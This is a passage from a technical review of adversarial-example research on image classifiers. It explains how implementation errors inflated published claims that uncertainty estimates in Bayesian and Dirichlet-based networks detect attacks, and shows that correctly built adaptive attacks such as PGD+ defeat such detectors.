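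Rabanser and Papernot therefore bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, as with the coin tosses.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the accuracy lost on those inputs because the model falls short of the best classifier.
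- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs, compared with accepting those on which this model is most likely to be right.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the random error from a finite test set, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ covers imperfect training and differences between the training and test distributions.

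The terms overlap and their sum is only an upper limit on the gap, so they can't be read as shares of it. The formula given for $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ also contains an error. In a two-class problem, it equals zero for a model that always predicts class 1, even where class 0 is more likely, and the bound can then fail. The bound holds if the term is defined as its description in words implies.

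Only the ranking term measures the quality of the uncertainty estimate itself. In the idealised adversarial test, the network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, so the ranking term equals the whole gap. On ordinary data, ambiguous labels account for part of the gap, so the adversarial test isolates ranking better. However, it measures ranking only for the attack that produced the images.

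The analysis also shows why better calibration seldom improves a detection score. Many calibration methods apply an increasing function to the confidence values, which keeps them in the same order. AUROC, AUC-PR, ASA and the gap depend only on that order, so they don't change. Temperature scaling divides all the raw class scores by one constant before the softmax, which can reorder a few inputs. But when Rabanser and Papernot applied it to three networks on CIFAR-100, it improved calibration and left the gap almost the same. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging several predictions changes the order. Some methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every input in a confidence range the same value, so the choice among tied inputs is effectively random. In his thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser concludes that calibration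 alone can't fix ranking errors.

The gap also grew when the test data moved away from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with increasingly severe corruptions, and a cancer-detection network on tissue images from a different hospital. The more severe the corruption, the further selective accuracy fell below its ceiling. Since the ceiling already allows for the lower accuracy, the networks' uncertainty estimates had also become worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, even without an attacker.

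## Implementation errors that make detection look better than it is

The code behind a detection score may not run the experiment that the paper describes. Feng and colleagues checked the code of all four papers that they knew of that claimed adversarial robustness for Bayesian networks, had public code and had not yet been refuted. One, by Smith and Gal, tested detection, and the other three tested whether Bayesian networks still classify attacked images correctly. All four contained errors that favoured the networks, and none of their claims held once the errors were corrected.

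Errors in the accuracy studies matter for detection too, because a weak attack may leave uncertainty high and make detection look easy. Feng and colleagues also cite the security researcher Florian Tramèr, who showed in 2022 that anyone with a reliable detector could in principle use it to build a robust classifier, though this would take a lot of computation. A claim of near-perfect detection therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim of robust classification.

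### Faults in the cats-and-dogs experiment

The network that Smith and Gal used contains batch-normalisation layers, which keep hidden values on a similar scale by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of images. At test time they should be fixed averages saved from training, so that an image's output doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. Smith and Gal's code left the layers in training mode and ran the clean, noisy and attacked images separately. Suppose a hidden value is 3 for both a clean image and an attacked one. If the clean batch has a mean of 2 and the attacked batch a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, the layer outputs 1 for the clean image and −1 for the attacked one. The uncertainty score could therefore depend on which group an image belonged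 to, information that a deployed detector wouldn't have.

The noisy images had a worse problem. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, and the code re-centred them before adding noise and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. Almost every value became exactly 0 or 1. The network normally receives images whose pixels differ by tens of brightness levels, so the noisy images were practically blank to it and nearly identical to one another. Their epistemic uncertainty was very low. They were among the negatives, so ranking attacked photographs above these practically blank images raised the detector's score.

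This could account for much of the published result. If half of the negatives were noisy, and every noisy one had lower mutual information than the attacked images, an AUROC of only 0.46 against the clean images, slightly worse than chance, would be enough to produce the published 0.73. It could also explain why mutual information seemed so much better than entropy. If the dropout passes all gave a blank picture nearly even probabilities across the classes, its entropy would be high and its mutual information low, so including such pictures as negatives would raise the AUROC for mutual information and lower it for entropy.

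When Feng and colleagues fixed the batch normalisation, the distortion from the clipped images grew. The two errors had perhaps partly cancelled each other, because batch normalisation in training mode rescaled each batch of near-identical images by that batch's own small spread, which restored some of the differences between them.

The third fault was in the attack, which applied the softmax twice. After correcting all three, Feng and colleagues ran PGD with ten steps and a budget of 10/255. Selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as they rejected more inputs, whether they used total or epistemic uncertainty, and it fell further with 40 steps. Because the gradients shrank during the longer attack, Feng and colleagues also built a two-stage version. It first attacks the network with dropout switched off, then spends 40 steps lowering the uncertainty of the dropout network. This attack cut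 accuracy to 2%.

They didn't recompute the AUROC, so nobody can say from their results what the 0.73 becomes.

### Applying the softmax twice

All four studies had this error, and it is easy to make. An ordinary network usually outputs raw scores, and standard attack software applies the softmax itself when it computes the loss. A Bayesian network has to average its predictions after the softmax, so it outputs probabilities. Software that expects raw scores then puts these probabilities through a second softmax. For two classes with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the result for the likelier class is

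$$\frac{e^{0.99}}{e^{0.99} + e^{0.01}} \approx 0.73$$

and the other class gets 0.27. Even complete certainty comes out as 0.73. The next table shows what this does to the attacker's loss. The slope is how fast the loss rises as the raw score of the true class falls relative to the other.

| Probability of the true class | Correct loss | Correct slope | Loss with second softmax | Slope with second softmax |
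|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.0001 |

With the correct loss, the slope stays close to 1 once the network is confidently wrong, so an attack can keep increasing the network's confidence in the wrong class. With the second softmax, the slope falls back towards zero as soon as the label has changed. An attack whose steps depend on the size of the gradient then slows down and leaves the network less confident in the wrong class, which makes the image easier to detect.

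How much this error matters depends on the attack. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. With two classes, the second softmax doesn't change that sign, because its output rises with the original probability. In exact arithmetic, a sign-based attack on a single prediction would produce the same images with or without the error, so this was probably the least important of the three faults in the cats-and-dogs experiment. With ten classes, the second softmax's output also depends on how probability is divided among the wrong classes, which can flip the sign for some pixels.

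### Averaging in the wrong place

Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, reported that Bayesian networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST resist FGSM and PGD. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. Both attacked a Bayesian network by computing a gradient for each sampled set of weights and averaging the gradients. This raises the average of the networks' losses, whereas the user sees the averaged prediction. If $p_i$ is the probability that sampled network $i$ gives to the true class, the two targets are

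$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i -\log p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

The average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the average, and can be far larger. Two invented examples with two classes and three networks show why this difference matters to an attacker.

| Probability of the true class in each network | Average of the losses | Averaged probability | Loss of the average |
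|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.000001 | 4.68 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

Only the lower row changes the label, but an attack on the average of the losses prefers the upper one. The gradients differ in the same way:

$$\nabla\Big(-\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\Big) = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla(-\log p_i)$$

When the loss is computed on the ensemble's average prediction, each network's gradient is weighted by the probability that network still gives to the true class, so the attack concentrates on networks it hasn't yet fooled. Averaging the networks' separate losses instead weights all the gradients equally, and the largest gradient tends to come from a network that is already badly wrong.

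A cruder shortcut is to compute each attack gradient from a single randomly sampled network. Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this when they tested a penalty term meant to make Bayesian networks robust. Roland Zimmermann had already criticised a similar evaluation of another Bayesian defence in 2019. When he averaged gradients over several samples, the defence's measured robustness fell considerably.

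### Gradients that round to zero

Gradient masking is any effect that defeats an attack by making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists numerical difficulties as one cause of gradient masking and notes that it can happen without the defender's knowledge.

Feng and colleagues found that very large raw scores had produced zero gradients in the networks of Carbone and colleagues. If the true class's score leads by 200, for example, the other class has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is proportional to this probability, so it is also zero, and the attack does not change the image. Feng and colleagues divided the raw scores by 100 while constructing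 the attack, which in this example reduces the lead to 2 and raises the other class's probability to 0.12. They then tested the attacked images on the original networks, so the rescaling affected only the search for attacks.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST as originally reported and after all the corrections. The clean figures come from the re-evaluation.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
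|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Some of the fall in accuracy from 97.0% to 2.2% must come from the larger attack budget rather than the errors. Carbone and colleagues report 15 PGD steps and a budget of 0.1, whereas Feng and colleagues used 40 steps and a budget of 0.3, which lets the attacker change each pixel three times as much.

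The effect of these errors is clearer when the attack budget is held fixed. Feng and colleagues found the same double softmax and averaged gradients in a 2021 study of certified robustness by Wicker and colleagues. Correcting them lowered the accuracy of a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network on FashionMNIST from 40% to about 6% at the same budget of 0.1.

Besides sampling only one network, Jiaru Zhang and colleagues' code set the PGD step size to 100,000, though pixel values run only from 0 to 1. After a step that long, the projection puts nearly every pixel at one end of its allowed range, so the attack can't make small corrections. Feng and colleagues used a step size of one tenth of the perturbation budget.

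| Budget | FGSM, original code | FGSM, corrected | PGD, original code | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 44.2% | 24.0% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 25.3% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

The faulty code overstated accuracy by a factor of two or more in most of these cases, but its results already showed that PGD breaks the network.

### Warning signs in the published tables

A careful reader could have suspected a problem from the results in Carbone and colleagues' paper, without opening the code. On MNIST, their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network was 96.0% accurate under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, but only 85.0% accurate under a control that changes every pixel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst change within the budget, so the network's true robust accuracy can't be higher than 85%, and PGD must have missed errors that exist. Carbone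 and colleagues instead took the results as confirmation that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the work, published the paper's reviews (2020). None of the four reviewers asked why random changes did more damage than PGD, although three answered "No" under reproducibility. One asked for an ordinary network as a baseline, which would have been a good test of the attack because PGD normally breaks an undefended network easily.

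Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory, which applies to very wide networks with unlimited data and an exact posterior. Such a network fits the data perfectly, so its loss can rise only in directions that lead off the data manifold. For every network whose loss rises in one of these directions, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient, so the two gradients cancel in the Bayesian average. Bortolussi and colleagues closed the gap in the proof by also assuming that the manifold is flat. But the theorem covers only the gradient at the data point itself. The loss can be level there and still rise steeply a short distance away, where an attack with a random starting point would search.

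A revised version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper reports more modest numbers and doesn't mention the audit. With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, PGD lowered the accuracy of a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network from 91.4% to 86.4%, and that of an ordinary network from 98.4% to 33.4%. The attack still averages gradients. The revision adds an attack that estimates gradients from how the output responds to small changes in the input, without using the network's own gradients. This attack was also less effective against the Bayesian networks, which partly answers the criticism about gradient masking. But small changes also have no visible effect where the probabilities have rounded to exactly 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues saw no significant advantage over ordinary training in their own networks at smaller budgets either.

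### When the attack code is wrong in the other direction

Bugs can also make a defence look worse than it is. Stanislav Fort helped develop a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, and a team of attackers reported that it had almost no robustness. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced that result to the attack's projection step. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget of 8/255 from the output of the previous round instead of from the original image. The largest pixel change grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could reach 160/255.

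The attackers acknowledged the bug, but their corrected paper, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still finds the defence weak. On CIFAR-10 it kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, but only 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. The defence combines its predictions using an unusual operation that masks gradients. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when the attack targeted a copy that used a simple average instead and the resulting images were transferred to the real network. Averaging over the defence's randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. Feng and colleagues sensibly recommend AutoAttack when PGD fails, but these results show that surviving AutoAttack isn't enough to establish robustness for a model whose predictions involve randomness.

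### Checks for a new paper

Several checks need only the published results.

- At the same budget, PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and FGSM should do more than random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$.
- Accuracy should approach zero as the budget grows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports this curve for its own defence, along with a loss that rises steadily. Accuracy above chance at a budget of half the pixel range, which is enough to turn any image grey, means that the attack has failed.
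- The same attack should break an ordinary, undefended network.

Others need the code, or authors willing to run it.

- Print the attacker's loss. With ten classes, a second softmax confines it to between 1.46 and 2.46, while the correct loss is near zero for a confident right answer and has no upper limit.
- Run one image alone and then in a batch, with the same dropout units removed each time. The outputs should match. With dropout left free, repeated passes should differ.
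- Count how many gradients are exactly zero. If many are, rescale the raw scores, or attack a few fixed samples of the weights and transfer the images.
- Save the attacked and noisy images, and use a separate script to measure the largest change and the range of pixel values. Zhang and colleagues adopted this practice after their own bug. Looking at a few of the images would also have exposed the clipped noise in the cats-and-dogs experiment.
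- Test the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of the defended network so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The defence's original evaluation code passed this test only 60% of the time.
- For a detector, check that the attack targets the uncertainty score as well as the label. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* does this with PGD+, an attack from Feng and colleagues that first changes the prediction and then lowers its uncertainty.

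## Adversarial example detection under strong attacks

When the attack code is correct, uncertainty is usually a poor detector of adversarial examples. After auditing the earlier papers, Feng and colleagues trained their own Bayesian networks and attacked them with PGD. In ten of the eleven combinations of dataset and inference method in their main results, rejecting the most uncertain inputs worked worse than rejecting inputs at random.

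### Bayesian networks under PGD and PGD+

The experiments compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference with an independent Gaussian for every weight, and function-space variational inference. The networks were a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The attacker had full access to the model, including samples from its posterior, and used ten of these samples to compute each gradient. The network averaged 100 samples for its final prediction. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which are standard in robustness research and large enough to make an undefended network misclassify nearly everything.

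FGSM and a 40-step version of PGD targeted only the label. A third attack, PGD+, had two stages of 40 steps each. If $\bar p(x)$ is the averaged prediction and $\hat y$ the class that the network assigns to the original image, the stages are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\bar p(x^t), \hat y)\big), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x H[\bar p(x^t)]\big)$$

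The first stage of PGD+ moves the image away from the predicted class, and the second lowers the entropy of the network's resulting prediction. Both stages share one perturbation budget, measured from the original image. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label, because the first stage uses the network's prediction instead. PGD+ was stronger than both 80 steps of PGD on the label alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the two objectives.

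The table gives average selective accuracy (ASA) in percent. The last three columns are for an even mix of clean and attacked images. If every attack succeeds, a random ranking scores about 50% on this mix and a completely reversed one scores about 15%.

| Dataset and method | Clean only | Clean and noisy | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
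| MNIST, dropout | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST, variational | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST, function-space | 100.0 | 98.8 | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.0 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 99.2 | 99.1 | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 99.0 | 98.9 | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| FashionMNIST, function-space | 98.6 | 97.9 | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
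| CIFAR-10, dropout | 99.4 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, variational | 99.4 | 99.4 | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 99.1 | 99.0 | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods score about 99% on both baselines but only about 20% under PGD and PGD+. The uncertainty estimates therefore identify a network's ordinary errors almost perfectly, but give close to the worst possible ranking when an attacker chooses the errors.

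The uncertainty estimates did much better against FGSM, which left uncertainty no lower than on clean images. Failed attacks account for part of the higher scores, since the CIFAR-10 networks still classified 26% to 44% of FGSM images correctly. But the scores are well above chance even after allowing for that, so researchers who tested only FGSM could honestly report that uncertainty detects adversarial examples.

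PGD+ usually lowered the score more than PGD did, especially for function-space variational inference on MNIST, but it lowered the score slightly less for the dropout network on MNIST. One possible reason is that nothing in the second stage keeps the predicted label fixed, so some images may return to a confident and correct prediction, which raises selective accuracy.

The experiment used only total uncertainty. Attacked images with very low entropy must also have low mutual information, but most clean images have low mutual information too, so these results alone don't show how mutual information would have ranked attacked images relative to clean ones.

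### Why an attack on the label also lowers uncertainty

PGD's loss contains no uncertainty term, yet PGD defeated the detector almost as thoroughly as PGD+. This follows from the loss that PGD maximises, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. In a single network with raw scores $z_k$, the slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for every wrong class } k$$

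Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.1 and two wrong classes have 0.6 and 0.3. Raising the score of the leading wrong class increases the loss twice as fast as raising the score of the runner-up. The attack therefore tends to raise the leading class's score more, and as that class's probability grows, this tendency gets stronger. After many steps, the model usually makes the confident, low-entropy mistakes that Smith and Gal described.

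PGD also keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, whereas FGSM stops after one step. The negative log-likelihood of the accepted predictions is consistent with this. For the dropout network on CIFAR-10, it averaged 2.67 on the mix with FGSM images and 10.64 on the mix with PGD images. A loss of 10.64 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 40,000 for the true class.

Against a Bayesian neural network, the attack must also make the sampled networks predict the same wrong class. This is often possible because networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and an image built to fool one frequently fools another.

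### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo exception

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST kept an ASA of 63% under PGD and 60% under PGD+, which contradicts Feng and colleagues' statement that all methods fail and come close to the minimum score. They acknowledge in their discussion that it held up better than the other methods, but not that it beat chance. Although the attack fooled this network as completely as the others, leaving it 0.6% accurate on attacked digits, its uncertainty still carried some information about which predictions were wrong. The uncertainty scored 0.38 under PGD on a scale where 0 is a random ordering and 1 is a perfect one.

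This is weak evidence for Smith and Gal's view that better inference preserves disagreement that dropout loses. However, the advantage disappeared on FashionMNIST, where the method's ASA was 48% under PGD, just below chance, and 41% under PGD+. Clothing is harder to classify than digits, so the model may have been more uncertain about the clean images than about the attacked ones.

It is also unclear how good the posterior samples were. The appendix describes a run on 10,000 MNIST training images that discarded 100 samples and then kept 100, with 20 steps per sample. The whole run took 4,000 gradient steps, whereas Izmailov and colleagues report that a single sample can take tens of thousands. The run reached about 96% accuracy, which matches the network from the audit of Carbone and colleagues. The network in the main results reached 99.3%, so those results may come from a different run.

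Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also required too much computation to run on the ResNet-18 or on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues say their network has about 100,000 weights, although the layer sizes they list imply at least 430,000. Both figures are far below the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18. They leave open whether a larger network with faithful inference would be more robust. A stronger attack might also remove the remaining advantage on MNIST, since they stopped tuning their attacks once the attacks had broken the networks.

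### Dirichlet-based models at different attack sizes

Testing with a fixed, fairly large attack budget doesn't show whether uncertainty can be used to detect smaller attacks. Kopetzki and colleagues varied the attack size when they tested four Dirichlet-based models. PriorNet is the kind of model that Malinin and Gales train on unfamiliar data. PostNet estimates the density of the training data around an input, DDNet is trained to imitate an ensemble, and EvNet is trained with a squared-error loss.

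Their main score was the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is highest when the distribution is flat. With two classes, it is 0 for $\alpha = (1, 1)$ and about −1.9 for $\alpha = (100, 100)$. They expected larger perturbations to be easier to detect because the perturbed images differ more from natural ones.

The table shows the AUC-PR for separating PGD-attacked images from clean CIFAR-10 images, with each model's accuracy on the attacked images in parentheses. A random ranking scores 50% and a completely reversed one scores 30.7%. The radius is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74.

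| Radius | PostNet | PriorNet | DDNet | EvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.4 (73.5) | 53.3 (77.8) | 55.8 (73.9) | 48.4 (71.7) |
| 0.2 | 66.9 (51.7) | 56.0 (68.4) | 60.5 (59.1) | 46.9 (48.8) |
| 0.5 | 42.1 (13.2) | 55.6 (54.0) | 57.3 (20.5) | 46.3 (11.5) |
| 1.0 | 32.9 (2.2) | 49.2 (37.9) | 38.7 (1.5) | 46.3 (2.7) |
| 2.0 | 31.6 (0.8) | 42.2 (17.5) | 32.3 (0.0) | 44.5 (1.5) |
| 4.0 | 31.2 (0.3) | 35.4 (5.1) | 31.4 (0.0) | 42.5 (0.4) |

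Larger PGD attacks were harder to detect. For three of the models, detection peaked at a radius of 0.2 and then fell below chance, while EvNet never rose above chance. As with Feinman and colleagues' longer attack, a larger budget probably lets PGD push images well past the region of high uncertainty near the class boundary. With one-step FGSM at a radius of 4, all four models scored between 62% and 77%, so the Dirichlet-based models repeat the pattern that Feng and colleagues found in Bayesian networks.

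Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that none of the models can detect PGD label attacks with any uncertainty measure, but their appendix contains exceptions. On CIFAR-10, PostNet's mutual information separated the largest attacks from clean images with an AUC-PR of 80.7%, even though its differential entropy ranked them almost completely backwards. On MNIST, DDNet scored 86.3% at a radius of 4, where its accuracy was only 0.2%. These attacks succeeded and were detected, but they targeted only the label. An attacker who knew which measure the detector used could lower that measure as well.

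An attacker can also choose the radius. On a dataset of motor-current measurements, an attack with a radius of 0.5 cut PostNet's accuracy to 4%, and the AUC-PR was only 37%. The AUC-PR was 99% at a radius of 4, but that offers no protection because the attacker has no reason to use a radius that large.

### The cost of evading an uncertainty detector

Security researchers often measure how much larger a perturbation must be to evade a detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this for ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. One of these detectors, proposed by Feinman and colleagues, used dropout variance. It caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's standard attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacks were not designed to evade it.

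Their first adaptive attack added the detector to the network as an extra class and failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. The variance comes from probabilities, which change by orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single weight could balance the detector against the classifier. They then dropped the detector from the objective altogether. They fixed $K$ random dropout patterns and looked for the smallest change that made every resulting network predict the same target class $t$:

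$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z_j$ is the vector of raw scores under dropout pattern $j$, and $\kappa$ sets how far the target class must lead. If enough patterns agree on $t$, new random patterns will probably agree too, so the variance is low. This version evaded the detector 98% of the time.

Evading the dropout detector raised the average length of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken", which explains why later papers disagree about whether it was broken. But people still couldn't see the changes on CIFAR-10, and both lengths are well below the maximums that Feng and colleagues' budgets allow, 8.4 on MNIST and 1.74 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because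 the two attacks limit different measures of distance, but it suggests why a detector that forces attackers to use larger perturbations can still fail completely at a standard budget.

The same tests show why detection on MNIST can look better than it is. One of the ten detectors relied on a statistical difference between attacked and clean digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in natural MNIST images but not in attacked ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. A Dirichlet-based model's success on MNIST could have a similar cause, although nobody has checked this.

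Requiring low uncertainty may add almost nothing to the size of the perturbation. A group led by Kathrin Grosse studied this with Gaussian process classifiers, Bayesian models that place a distribution directly over functions. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, had reported that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many cases. A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty part of the attack:

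$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{confidence}(x + \delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{uncertainty}(x + \delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

The attack fooled the Gaussian process every time, although the final confidence was often slightly below the target, at about 0.948. Removing the uncertainty constraint barely reduced the size of the perturbations. On the task of telling 3s from 8s, the average size per pixel was 0.029 without the constraint and 0.030 with it. The images also fooled Bayesian neural networks that the attack had never used, often with high confidence and low uncertainty, so an attacker may not need access to the target's posterior. The tasks were small, with two classes each and a Gaussian process tuned on only 750 examples, so the constraint might require noticeably larger perturbations on larger problems.

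### Damaging uncertainty without changing a label

An attacker can make a model's uncertainty estimates useless without causing any new errors. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a company that grants loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. Raising the model's confidence in its existing mistakes would lead the company to lend to applicants who won't repay, and checking the model's accuracy wouldn't detect the attack.

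Their attack, ACE, takes one step along the gradient of the confidence $\kappa$:

$$\tilde x = \begin{cases} x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa) & \text{if the prediction is correct} \\ x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the step changes the predicted class, the attack repeats it with a smaller $\varepsilon$, and eventually returns the original image if the class still changes. The attack thus lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones without changing any predicted class.

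The next table converts Galil and El-Yaniv's ImageNet results from AURC to ASA. The last column is the lowest ASA any ranking could have at the network's accuracy, which is between 71% and 78% in every row.

| Model and score | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 93.0% | 73.1% | 44.5% | 41.8% |
| Five ResNet-50 networks, averaged softmax | 93.6% | 84.5% | 47.7% | 44.1% |
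| MobileNetV2, entropy of 30 dropout passes | 90.5% | 65.7% | 37.7% | 36.2% |
| MobileNetV2, variance of 10 dropout passes | 88.0% | 62.9% | 37.6% | 35.9% |

At the larger budget, every score comes within four points of the worst possible value. Ensembles resist the smaller attack better but help little against the larger one. In the two dropout rows, the attack targeted the ordinary softmax output with dropout switched off, so here too an attacker didn't need to target the detector's own score. Attacking the softmax output did more harm to the variance, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, than attacking the variance directly, which left an ASA of 54.7%.

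The attack needs only very small perturbations because it never has to push an image across a class boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and the actual changes averaged about half a level. Rounding when the image is saved could therefore erase much of the attack. A more basic limitation is that the attacker must know each input's true label to tell which predictions are mistakes, whereas PGD+ doesn't need the label. A fraudulent loan applicant might know it, but someone attacking a large stream of unlabelled images wouldn't.

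A standard detection test would miss this kind of harm because it counts only changed labels as adversarial examples.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

These particular detectors failed, but a better one might exist. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves a general result about how much a better detector would achieve.

The theorem treats the classifier and the detector as one system that either outputs a class or rejects the input. The system is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every perturbed image within $\varepsilon$, outputs the correct class or rejects. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. If the system is robust on 90% of images at distance $\varepsilon$, the theorem shows that it can be converted into a classifier that never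 rejects and is correct on at least 90% of images under any attack within $\varepsilon / 2$.

Given a possibly attacked image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts the image, output its class.
2. If it rejects the image, search all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the class of that point.
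3. If there is no such point, output a random class.

To see why this works, suppose that the system is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ and that an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. The search in step 2 can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other point $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

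$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

If a robust detector accepts a point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it must classify that point correctly. Error-correcting codes work the same way, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Besides halving the radius, the construction requires a search that makes the resulting classifier unusable in practice. For a CIFAR-10 image, the search covers a region in 3,072 dimensions, and finding an accepted point for a neural network is a non-convex problem with no known efficient solution. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computation, limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty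 is in generalising to new ones. If extra computation at test time doesn't solve that problem, a very robust detector would be as surprising as a very robust classifier.

This gives readers a way to check a detection claim. Papers rarely report robustness in the theorem's sense, but error rates at a fixed threshold give a lower bound on it:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \ge 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - R$$

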